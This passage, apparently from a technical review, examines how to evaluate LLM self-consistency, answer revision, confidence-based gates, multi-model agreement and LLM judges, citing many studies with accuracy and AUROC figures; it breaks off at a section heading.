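Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, shuffled the options twice and sampled 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same text in both orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Accuracy also appeared to fall, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini, though with so few questions the uncertainty ranges overlap. This check doesn't require an answer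 key. If the majority answer changes when the options are reordered, the earlier agreement depended partly on position.

Khanbayov and Kurban also redrew charts in eight styles without changing the data. For all three models, agreement between answers across the redrawn versions predicted correctness better than agreement across repeated samples of one version. Varying the form of a question seems to be a stricter test of an answer than repeating the question in the same words.

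Taking more samples does not solve the problem, because it only measures the model's preference more precisely. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to test how much of the agreement on wrong answers such preferences could explain. For each question, they estimated how often GPT-4.1 models chose each wrong answer in other participants' runs, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. In their own tests of five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

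Zhang, Tang and colleagues also measured how well agreement separates right majorities from wrong ones, and found an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, found an AUROC of only 0.53 with six samples and 0.57 with 24 for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting by small models made most results worse on hard science problems, and that agreement did not predict when this would happen.

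Agreement was still useful in Ding's data for deciding when to stop sampling. A simulated rule that stopped once a consensus had formed needed 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. The rule only needs to predict the majority answer among all 50 samples, which agreement does well even when that answer is wrong.

Stopping in the middle of a reply is riskier. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that interrupts a model's reasoning at intervals, asks for an answer and ends the reasoning when the answers agree. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which the answers agreed but were wrong. The model had settled on a wrong value in 24.6% of them. In 56.7% it had not yet reached a conclusion, and the other 18.7% were side effects of the required output format. These figures come from one small model on one mathematics benchmark, but they are a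 good reason to calculate agreement only from finished replies.

### Refining several samples and then voting

Self-correction and voting can also work together. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had a model solve each problem eight times, revised each solution separately over four rounds, and took the most common final answer. Each round used three calls to the model: one to continue or rewrite the solution, one to criticise it and one to correct it. They tested four open-weight models on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose for all four, compared with a vote over eight unrevised solutions:

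| Model | Vote without revision | Vote after revision | Problems with at least two different final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% | 97% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 24.9% | 97% |

Bilal and colleagues track four quantities from round to round. Recovery and regression require an answer key. Recovery is the share of all problems on which the majority answer goes from wrong to right, and regression is the share on which it goes from right to wrong. Diversity and agreement can be measured without a key. Diversity is the share of problems with at least two different answers among the eight, and agreement is the share on which all eight match.

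The quantities that need no key are a poor guide to the gain. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B had the same final diversity, but one gained 12.5 points and the other 4.5. The measures are also coarse, because a problem counts as diverse if even one of its eight answers differs from the rest. In the researchers' worked example, five of the eight final answers were right and the other three all differed from one another. That problem counts as diverse, just as it would if all eight answers had differed.

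The example also suggests why voting can help. For some models and rounds, the correction step changed more individual answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, yet the majority vote became more accurate over the whole procedure. When the newly wrong answers differ from one another and the newly right ones agree, a vote discards many of the new errors. It no longer does so if the newly wrong answers also agree with one another.

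It is much less clear that revision was a better use of computation than drawing more samples. Eight solutions, each revised in four rounds of three calls, require 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls to the model, while the plain vote used eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the methods at equal compute, which a fair test of revision requires. If eight plain samples take eight times as much computation as one, their estimates imply that revision used 6 to 34 times as much as the plain vote, depending on the model.

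Some evidence suggests that more plain samples would have added little. On AIME problems from 2024, the number of distinct lines of reasoning rose from about 1.2 with two samples to only 2.5 with 32. But voting can become more accurate without new lines of reasoning, so this result does not replace the missing comparison.

The largest gain was on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4% with the plain vote to 58.0%. Most of this gain did not depend on self-criticism, since the model still reached 55.6% without the critique step. Because the starting score was so low, some of the gain may reflect first solutions that were unfinished or unreadable.

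Three of the five benchmarks are also small. The two AIME sets have 30 problems each and AMC has 40, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 7.5-point gain on AMC amounts to three problems. When Bilal and colleagues varied the number of rounds from two to five, Ministral-8B's accuracy on AMC was 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0%, with no clear trend. Swings of that size are about what chance would produce with 40 problems.

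### Agreement between different models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them does not reliably avoid one model's habits. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Their general preferences among the options would have produced about five matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar excess of matches with GPT-4.1. The excess for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant, but it and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on only 12 questions.

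*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency across hundreds of models. Models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were both more accurate.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much information a panel of models contains. If k models have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

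k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

Unanimous agreement among models is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if the models made errors independently. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. However, the answer key was the majority label from 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

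The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote often missed it because models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

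These comparisons are a little unfair to voting when there is no key, because we can't tell which model is best. The average member of Kohli's panel was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel's majority was still 4.5 points better than a model picked at random. The majority answer from several models can be a sensible choice even though their agreement is poor evidence that it is right.

Forecasting questions have no answer key when they are asked. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

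### Models that see each other's answers

In all of these studies the models answered separately. Many systems instead show each model the others' answers and ask it to reconsider, which gives errors a new way to spread. Hu tested this with groups of 6 to 24 models that answered multiple-choice questions and then revised their answers over three rounds. On TruthfulQA, the final consensus was right in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the run, when most of a group started with the right answer, but in 0% to 32% when most started with a wrong one. The gap was wider on ARC's school science questions.

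A short calculation shows where a group should tip. Let p be the share of members who start with the right answer, and let μ be the share of the wrong members who favour the same wrong option. The right answer is the most common when p is greater than μ(1 − p), so the tipping point is

p = μ/(1 + μ)

As with repeated samples, shared errors do more damage than scattered ones. If every wrong member makes the same mistake, μ is 1 and the group needs half its members to start with the right answer. Hu measured μ at about 0.61, which gives a tipping point of 38%. A small adjustment for the members' confidence put the tipping point between 36% and 39%, depending on the model, close to where the groups actually tipped.

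Larger groups did no better, and hiding the members' confidence made no difference. A minority with the right answer lost to the majority in 71% to 100% of cases, though each run had no more than 21 such cases. Hu's explanation is that members can't reliably identify when their first answers were right, so they can't resist the majority only in those cases.

Hu also showed single models the invented answers of a panel of peers. When the whole panel gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often as they did with a divided panel. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, studied the effect in both directions, using four small open-weight models, seven datasets and six simulated peers:

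| Answers of the six peers | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three right, three different wrong ones | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong, all the same | 62.9% | – |
| All right | – | 51.5% |

Compared with a divided panel, a unanimous wrong panel raised the harm rate by 47.3 points, while a unanimous right panel raised the recovery rate by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. But the divided panel already pulled the models towards the right answer, which had three votes while each wrong answer had one. This left more room for the harm rate to rise than for the recovery rate. The questions that models first got wrong were probably also harder.

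The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers when the panel unanimously backed a wrong one, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4%. For Mistral-7B the asymmetry was reversed, with harm rising by 9.6 points and recovery by 15.5. The two papers are not fully independent evidence, because they share an author and use the same four small models for their main tests. Neither shows how current frontier models would respond.

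When the panel was unanimous and wrong, 56.8% of the answers that were wrong from the start changed to the panel's wrong answer, compared with 20.7% when the panel was divided. Agreement therefore rises as models with different errors adopt the same one. When models discuss a question, the evaluator should save their answers from before the discussion and calculate agreement from those, because later agreement partly measures how much the models influenced each other.

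### Whether diverse models and fresh contexts help

The best evidence for diversity suggests that how models differ matters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their replies to open-ended prompts. Two replies that share many patterns take less space when compressed together. After correcting for which characters each model tends to use, they calculated a distance between every pair of models without needing an answer key.

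Models that were further apart on this compression-based measure shared fewer errors on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where zero is the overlap expected by chance, shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. When distance was based on the meaning of the replies, shared errors barely varied, from 0.141 at one extreme to 0.139 at the other. An evaluator without labels could therefore use compression to choose the members of a panel. The benefit would be modest, since the partial correlation was only −0.216 and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

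In Hu's discussion groups, mixed groups of three different models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, below the 71% to 77% of their best member. They also scored below their best member on ARC. These results are compatible with Tieman and Markou's because Tieman and Markou measured models that answered alone. Different models may start with different errors and lose that advantage once they see each other's answers.

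A cheaper option is to have the same model review its answer in a new conversation, where it can't see the reasoning behind the answer. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for this. Suppose a review approves every right answer and half of the wrong ones. One approval then doubles the odds that an answer is right. Ten independent approvals would multiply the odds by about 1,000, but if the same wrong answers get through every time, ten approvals still only double them. Brilliant argues that a new conversation removes part of what the reviews have in common. The model's training is the same, so errors that come from it would remain.

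The experimental support is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents, programs and presentation scripts and had a model look for them. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its reports that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference from the fresh session was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over a single review, based on the first of three runs. Song's results support starting a new session before asking for a second review, but they don't show that a review in a fresh session is better than a single review in the original one.

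## Using confidence to decide which revisions to accept

After a revision, a system has two answers and must return one. Many systems choose with a gate, a rule that decides for each item either whether to attempt a revision or whether to accept one. Most gates keep the original answer when the model's confidence in it is high and allow a change when it is low. This raises accuracy only if confidence is lower for the answers that revision would correct than for those it would make wrong.

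### How to measure a model's confidence

Four signals are common:

- Token probabilities come from the process that produces the answer. The model gives each token a probability as it writes, and the evaluator averages the logarithms of these probabilities so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.
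- Stated confidence is the model's reply when the evaluator asks how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100.
- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "my answer is correct". The evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.
- An activation probe is a small classifier that makes a prediction from the numbers inside the model as it processes an answer. It has to learn from examples with known outcomes, so a probe for correctness needs an answer key.

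The agreement between repeated samples can also serve as a confidence score, at the cost of generating the samples.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) and reported encouraging results on a range of tasks. P(True) worked better when the model saw several of its own samples before judging one of them. They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, without reference to any particular answer. Those predictions carried over only partly to new tasks, where they were poorly calibrated.

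A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that 70% of the answers scored at 70% are right. An uncalibrated score can still work for a gate if it ranks answers well, but someone then has to choose the threshold below which the system revises, and they need labels to check that choice.

An average over token probabilities can hide a brief problem. To find such problems, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, scored each token by adding how much the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens had shifted since the previous step to how evenly those probabilities were spread. A reply's highest score predicted wrong answers on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. Replies with an early peak recovered more often than those with a late one. The models were small and the researchers did not test revision, but a gate could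 use the timing of the peak as well as its height.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

Low confidence could mean that the first answer is wrong, that the model is likely to change it, or that a change is likely to succeed. None of these implies the others. For example, a model that lacks the relevant fact may correctly assign low confidence to its answer and then replace it with another wrong one.

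In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) measured the three separately. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, 7,227 questions from TriviaQA. The model first gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then saw its answer and judged it correct or incorrect with a single letter. Finally, with the answer and the verdict in view, it answered the question again.

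Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. In the judging step, the model marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

Some of the gain may come from reasoning, which the first prompt forbade but the second answers often contained. The grades for the second answers are also less certain. GPT-4o graded both sets, and its grades agreed with a simple text comparison for 93.2% of the first answers but only 83.8% of the second, which were longer and harder to compare.

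The table shows how well each signal predicted each outcome, measured by AUROC. The verdict column uses the gap between the log-probabilities of "Y" and "N" when the model judged its answer.

| Outcome to predict | Answers | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Strength of verdict | These combined | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer is right | 7,227 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – | – |
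| The model calls its wrong answer wrong | 1,764 | 0.53 | 0.70 | – | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| The model changes its wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The change repairs the wrong answer | 856 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Token probabilities identified right answers about as well as stated confidence did, but they were almost useless for predicting which errors the model would detect. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to memory, where a person may fail to recall a fact but still recognise a wrong answer. In their explanation, token probabilities reflect recall, and the model assesses the answer separately once it is complete. As evidence, they report that scrambling the model's internal representation of the answer destroyed its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break after the answer recovered about 74% of that ability.

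No observable signal predicted which changes would succeed. Combined, the signals had an AUROC of 0.475, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The activation probe reached 0.614, so it ranked a successful change above an unsuccessful one about 61% of the time.

Accepting Gemma's revisions only when it had labeled its original answer wrong would have lost more than a third of its successful corrections. Gemma labeled 540 of its wrong answers wrong and changed 528 of them. It labeled the other 1,224 correct but still changed about 27% of them, or some 330. Roughly a third of the changes in each group succeeded. However, the rule would also have prevented changes to right answers that Gemma had labeled correct.

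The probe also beat the combined signals on Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring 0.679 against 0.575. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma's probe reached 0.862. That figure covers only items whose correct label was "neutral", so every successful change ended at the same label, and an evaluator without a key couldn't have selected those items. The probes also did not transfer between tasks, as one trained on TriviaQA scored 0.547 on MNLI and one trained on MNLI scored 0.477 on TriviaQA. Training such a probe on a labelled benchmark is therefore unlikely to help on a different, unlabelled task.

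Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma judge wrong answers that GPT-4o had invented for 1,929 of the questions. Gemma accepted as correct 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions, probably because a model's own errors are the ones it rates as most plausible. An evaluation with planted errors could easily overestimate how often a model will catch its own mistakes.

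### Why harmful changes are hard to filter out

After a model changes its answer, a filter has to decide whether to accept the change. Hu argues that this is the same problem as judging whether the first answer was right, because a change is harmful exactly when it abandons a right answer. Among changed answers, the filter's signal can therefore separate harmful changes from the rest only as well as it separates right first answers from wrong ones, whatever that signal is.

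In one of Hu's examples, a model correctly answers that an ice cube melts because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers then choose the reverse, and the model adopts their answer. A filter would have to identify the first answer as correct to block that change.

The argument follows from the definitions, but Hu's term "beneficial" can mislead. Hu applies it to any change where the first answer was wrong, including a change to another wrong answer. If 100 answers change, with 40 going from right to wrong, 35 from wrong to right and 25 from one wrong answer to another, Hu would call 60 of the changes beneficial, though only 35 produce a correct answer.

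To maximise accuracy, a system should accept a change when the revised answer is more likely to be right than the original. Suppose two original answers each have a 40% chance of being right, while their revisions have a 55% and a 10% chance. The system should accept the first change and reject the second, but a filter based only on the original answers would treat them alike. A filter that always identified wrong original answers would not need to predict which revisions repair them, since replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same. An imperfect filter does need some ability to predict repair, which Gemma's observable signals did not provide.

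Hu measured how well the best available signal identified correct first answers on multiple-choice questions. Across six model families, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 for Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA to 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC. Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.81 on ARC, lower than the 7B version, and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. On MATH, where answers are free text, two smaller models scored 0.58 and 0.62.

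Confidence was usually less reliable among changed answers alone. Hu tested four models on two benchmarks, prompting them to change their answers by telling them that an invented panel of peers disagreed. The AUROC for separating harmful changes from other changes was between 0.57 and 0.86, and in seven of the eight cases it was no higher than for first answers in general. The exception was based on 35 changes. Peer pressure may produce a different mix of changes from an ordinary request to review an answer, so these figures are only a rough guide to intrinsic revision.

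More elaborate filters did not help. A confidence gate tuned to catch about 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the useful ones, and did no better than a plain confidence threshold. Combining stated confidence with two measures of token probability lowered the average AUROC by 0.05 compared with the best single signal, though each test had only 120 questions.

Hu also trained a text classifier on the reasons that Qwen2.5-7B wrote for 452 changes, of which 333 were harmful. It scored 0.46, no better than guessing. The classifier used only word frequencies, so a model that could follow the reasoning might do better. But the result is a good reason not to accept a change just because its explanation sounds convincing.

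In a small preliminary test, Hu asked the model to state in advance what would justify a change. About 37% of 76 harmful changes did not meet the condition the model had set. Hu gives no equivalent figure for useful changes, so the test doesn't show whether the condition distinguishes harmful changes from useful ones.

A filter with new information might still work better. Hu notes that a tool, a retrieved document or a fresh solution of the problem can supply evidence that was missing when the model first answered. A revision may therefore be easier to judge when the model has recalculated the result than when it has only reconsidered it.

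### Steering a model towards keeping its answer

A researcher with access to a model's activations can try to prevent harmful changes instead of filtering them out afterwards. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Hu steered models along the direction that best separated right answers from wrong ones, to raise or lower their confidence in their own answers. If this worked selectively, the model would keep more of its right answers while still changing its wrong ones.

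Hu reports that harmful and beneficial changes rose and fell together. At moderate strengths, steering's effects on the two rates differed by less than 5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The Llama result on ARC is weaker evidence than it sounds, because steering moved neither rate by more than 1.3 points, which left little chance to see a difference. A second way of finding the steering direction gave a more informative result on TruthfulQA, where one setting lowered both rates by about 5 points.

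In Qwen2.5-3B, strong steering reduced changes to right answers more than changes to wrong ones. At the highest strength, the share of right answers that the model abandoned under peer pressure fell from 96% to about 33%, while the share of wrong answers it changed fell from 98% to about 68%. Hu does not consider this a usable filter because it blocks so many beneficial changes, and Llama showed no comparable effect.

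Whether the steering is worthwhile depends on the alternative. Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are right. Compared with accepting every change, the steering would save about 50 right answers and prevent at most 6 repairs, so it would be far better. But the model would still abandon about 26 right answers and repair at most 14 wrong ones, so keeping every first answer would be better still.

Lee found a similar trade-off when a user expressed doubt. When Qwen3-4B could not reason in its reply, it abandoned 6.1% of its right answers and corrected 13.8% of its wrong ones. When it was steered towards keeping its answer, it abandoned none of its right answers but corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, and accuracy stayed the same.

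Lee then added a gate that applied the push to keep an answer only when it predicted that the first answer was right. In some versions, the model was pushed to change its answer in the other cases. The gates predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.81, near the middle of Hu's range. The best combination of gate and threshold raised accuracy by 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, while a gate that used the answer key raised it by 6.9 and 1.5 points. The smaller model missed nearly all of the possible gain because its correctness was predicted imperfectly.

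### When a gate pays

How good a gate has to be depends on initial accuracy and on the harm and recovery rates. Suppose the gate flags some answers for revision and leaves the rest alone. Let f be the share of wrong answers that it flags and g the share of right answers. If the recovery rate r and the harm rate h are the same for flagged answers as for all answers, the net change is

Δ = (1 − a)fr − agh

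This is positive when

f/g > ah/((1 − a)r)

The rate at which the gate flags wrong answers, divided by the rate at which it flags correct answers, must be at least the factor on the right-hand side. For r = 0.30 and h = 0.05, that factor is 0.67 at 80% initial accuracy and 1.5 at 90%.

A factor below 1 means that even a gate that flags answers at random will raise accuracy, because revising everything would already do so. Such a gate can still be worse than no gate at all. To beat a system that revises every answer, the gate has to block more losses than repairs:

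(1 − g)/(1 − f) > (1 − a)r/(ah)

In the same example, the gate must leave right answers alone 1.5 times as often as wrong ones at 80% accuracy, but only 0.67 times as often at 90%. A useful gate has to pass both tests, as this comparison of net changes shows:

| Policy | a = 0.80 | a = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every first answer | 0 | 0 |
| Revise every answer | +2.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Weak gate: flags 60% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones | +1.8 points | −0.2 points |
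| Better gate: flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones | +2.8 points | +0.9 points |
| Perfect gate: flags every wrong answer and no right ones | +6.0 points | +3.0 points |

The weak gate flags wrong answers more often than right ones, but it still does worse than revising everything at 80% and worse than revising nothing at 90%.

The assumption of equal rates is often wrong. Gemma changed nearly all of the wrong answers it had flagged as wrong and about a quarter of those it had marked correct. A third of the changes succeeded, so the recovery rate was around 30% in the first group and 9% in the second. The formulas still hold if r and h are the rates for only the flagged answers in the first test and only the unflagged answers in the second, but measuring those rates requires labels.

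Chen and colleagues, in *The Calibration Floor*, applied the first test to small and mid-sized models, using only items with a readable answer both before and after revision. They also required a gain of at least one point, because a very strict gate can meet the required ratio while flagging almost nothing. In one simulated case, initial accuracy was 74%, and revision repaired 28% of the wrong answers but spoiled 96% of the right ones. To raise accuracy, a gate would have to flag wrong answers at nearly ten times the rate of right ones. A confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.80 could reach that ratio only at a very strict threshold, and the largest possible gain was 0.26 points.

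Of 25 real combinations of model and task, only one had both a good enough signal and room for a gate to improve on the two simple policies. The rest failed in different ways:

- In all six combinations with models of 0.8 or 2 billion parameters, the best confidence signal was too weak. Revision changed many answers and usually did net harm, but an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.79 was not enough to pick out the good changes.
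- In the 19 combinations with larger models, a perfect gate could have gained little. Even the most generous estimate, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, was 3.6 points over the better simple policy. Some of these combinations passed the ratio test easily because revision spoiled almost nothing, which also made a gate unnecessary.

The exception was Qwen3.5-9B on TriviaQA, where P(True) identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.767, above the 0.710 the test required. But Chen and colleagues picked P(True) as the best of five signals after seeing how each performed. When they fixed the signal in advance and set the threshold on separate questions, the gate gained 0.5 points and did not reliably beat choosing the same number of answers at random.

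### Gates that learn from labelled answers

Zhang gave gates a better chance of working by training them on examples labelled by whether revision had helped or harmed. Each gate used only the first answer and its by-products, such as token probabilities, the margin between "yes" and "no", the length of the reply, and whether the software could read a final answer. The results are evidence of what confidence can do when an answer key is available for training, but they don't show that an evaluator without one could build such gates.

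Zhang compared the gates with both simple policies:

| Model and benchmark | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BoolQ | 82.5% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
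| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ is the clearest success, raising accuracy by 5.2 points. Even so, it accepted 106 revisions that made a correct answer wrong, along with 276 that made a wrong answer correct.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Coder show why both comparisons are necessary. Llama-3.1-8B's gated score is 26 points above its first answers, but revision alone accounts for all but 0.6 of those points. Qwen3-Coder's gated score never fell below its first answers, so the gate would look harmless from that comparison alone, but it eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain from revision.

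Across the runs for which Zhang reports a gate, the gate beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 on BoolQ, 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Only nine of these 29 gates beat the better simple policy by at least one point, and seven of the nine were on BoolQ. With Qwen2-57B on BoolQ, the margin was 0.03 points, or one question.

It is also unclear how much of the success comes from confidence. Simple gates that used only confidence and token probabilities beat both policies in 10 of 17 runs on BoolQ, 4 of 14 on GSM8K and 1 of 15 on Corr2Cause. Gates that used only the format of the first answer beat both in 15 of 23, 2 of 18 and 5 of 19 runs on the same three datasets. The counts are not directly comparable because the runs differ, but some of the trained gates may work mainly by detecting replies that the software could not parse properly.

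Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory. For many runs, the surviving records don't show that the questions used to tune a gate were separate from those used to test it, and any overlap would make the gates look better than they are. Zhang also used recorded results with labels to choose between keeping, revising and gating for each model and benchmark. Even then, the chosen policy scored below the first answers in 10 of 82 cases.

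A gate that acts before revision can at least save computation. On BoolQ, the median trained gate avoided 57% of the tokens that revising every answer would have used, but only 8% on GSM8K and 3% on Corr2Cause. A rule applied after revision saves no computation, but it can compare the two answers and use any new working in the second. Zhang's gates acted before revision, so their failures don't show that a rule comparing both answers would also fail.

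Sometimes a gate is unnecessary because revision does little harm without one. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) describes a test on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, where 95.1% of the first programs passed. Revision without a gate lowered the score to 66.5% when the prompt forced a rewrite, but raised it to 96.3% with a milder prompt. Adding a gate to the milder prompt returned the score to 95.1%, because the gate let only one program through to revision and blocked two fixes. That difference of two programs could easily be chance. The gap between the two prompts is too large to be chance and much larger than the gate's effect.

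### Asking the model to apply its own confidence

The simplest method is to tell the model to keep its answer if it is confident and to update it otherwise. Loka Li and colleagues (2024) proposed this instruction, the If-or-Else prompt, in *Confidence Matters* and reported consistent gains in accuracy over the first answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, for example, rose from 74.9% to 77.1%. When the first and revised answers differed, a further prompt pointed out the conflict and asked for the best answer, which brought accuracy to 78.5%.

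The prompt therefore accounts for 2.2 points of the gain, and the extra round accounts for another 1.4. That round also gives the model a third attempt at the questions where its first two answers differed.

Chen and colleagues ran the published prompts and answer-reading code on 400 GSM8K problems with two newer models. Neither gained:

| Model | First answer | After the If-or-Else prompt | After the extra round |
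|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 85.5% | 88.2% |

Among answers that the software could read both times, final accuracy was unchanged for the smaller model and half a point higher for the larger, so the small overall losses came from the answer-marker problem described earlier. The failure shows that the prompt's benefit can't be assumed for a new model, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. In September 2024, OpenAI retired the version of GPT-3.5 that Li and colleagues used, so nobody can repeat the test on the same model. Both Qwen models also started with higher accuracy, which left fewer errors to repair.

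An instruction of this kind works only if the model's confidence is informative and the model acts on it. Lee's results cast doubt on the second condition. When replies were short, a system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect on its harm rate or recovery rate. Even with room for a full reply, the model abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given at least a 90% probability. An external gate that kept every answer at that level or above would have preserved those right answers, but also every wrong answer given with the same confidence.

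## Judging revisions of open-ended work

Any two drafts of an essay, a business plan or a page of advice will differ, so neither the change rate nor a majority vote is useful. Evaluators usually show both drafts to a language model, called the judge, and ask which is better. The reliability of the verdict depends on how they set up the comparison.

### A blind comparison

1. Remove every sign of which draft is the revision, including labels and openings such as "Here is the improved version".
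2. Show the judge each pair twice, with the drafts in opposite orders.
3. Count a win only if the judge picks the same draft both times, and record the other pairs as undecided.
4. Use a judge from a different model family than the writer.
5. Ask for both drafts at the same length, or report separately on pairs where the revision is longer.
6. Mix in pairs of unrevised drafts written from the same prompt, and treat one of each pair as the "revision".

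The order in which a model judge sees two texts can affect its verdict more than their content does. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models pairs of news summaries in both orders. GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also favoured whichever summary was labelled with their own name, even when the researchers had swapped the names. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels still biased verdicts in a test of ten models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

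Requiring a judge to pick the same text in both orders removes position bias, but it doesn't remove guessing. A judge that always picks whichever text it sees first will have no verdicts left, while one that picks at random will agree with itself on about half the pairs. Those random verdicts would split about evenly between first drafts and revisions, so the evidence of a preference is the split, not the number of verdicts that survive. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser rule. Its judges may declare a tie, and a win in one order with a tie in the other counts as a win.

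A revision may be better because it adds a section the first draft lacked, and controlling for length would hide that gain. Reporting the result both with and without the control is safer than choosing one.

The unrevised pairs show how the judge behaves when there is no revision to detect. Suppose the judge gives a stable verdict on 40 of 100 such pairs, 21 for one side and 19 for the other. If the revision then wins 38 of 100 revision pairs and the first draft wins 17, the judge is responding to something the revision changed. A split of 21 to 19 on the revision pairs would reflect only the ordinary differences between two attempts at the same task.

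### What 76 comparisons can show

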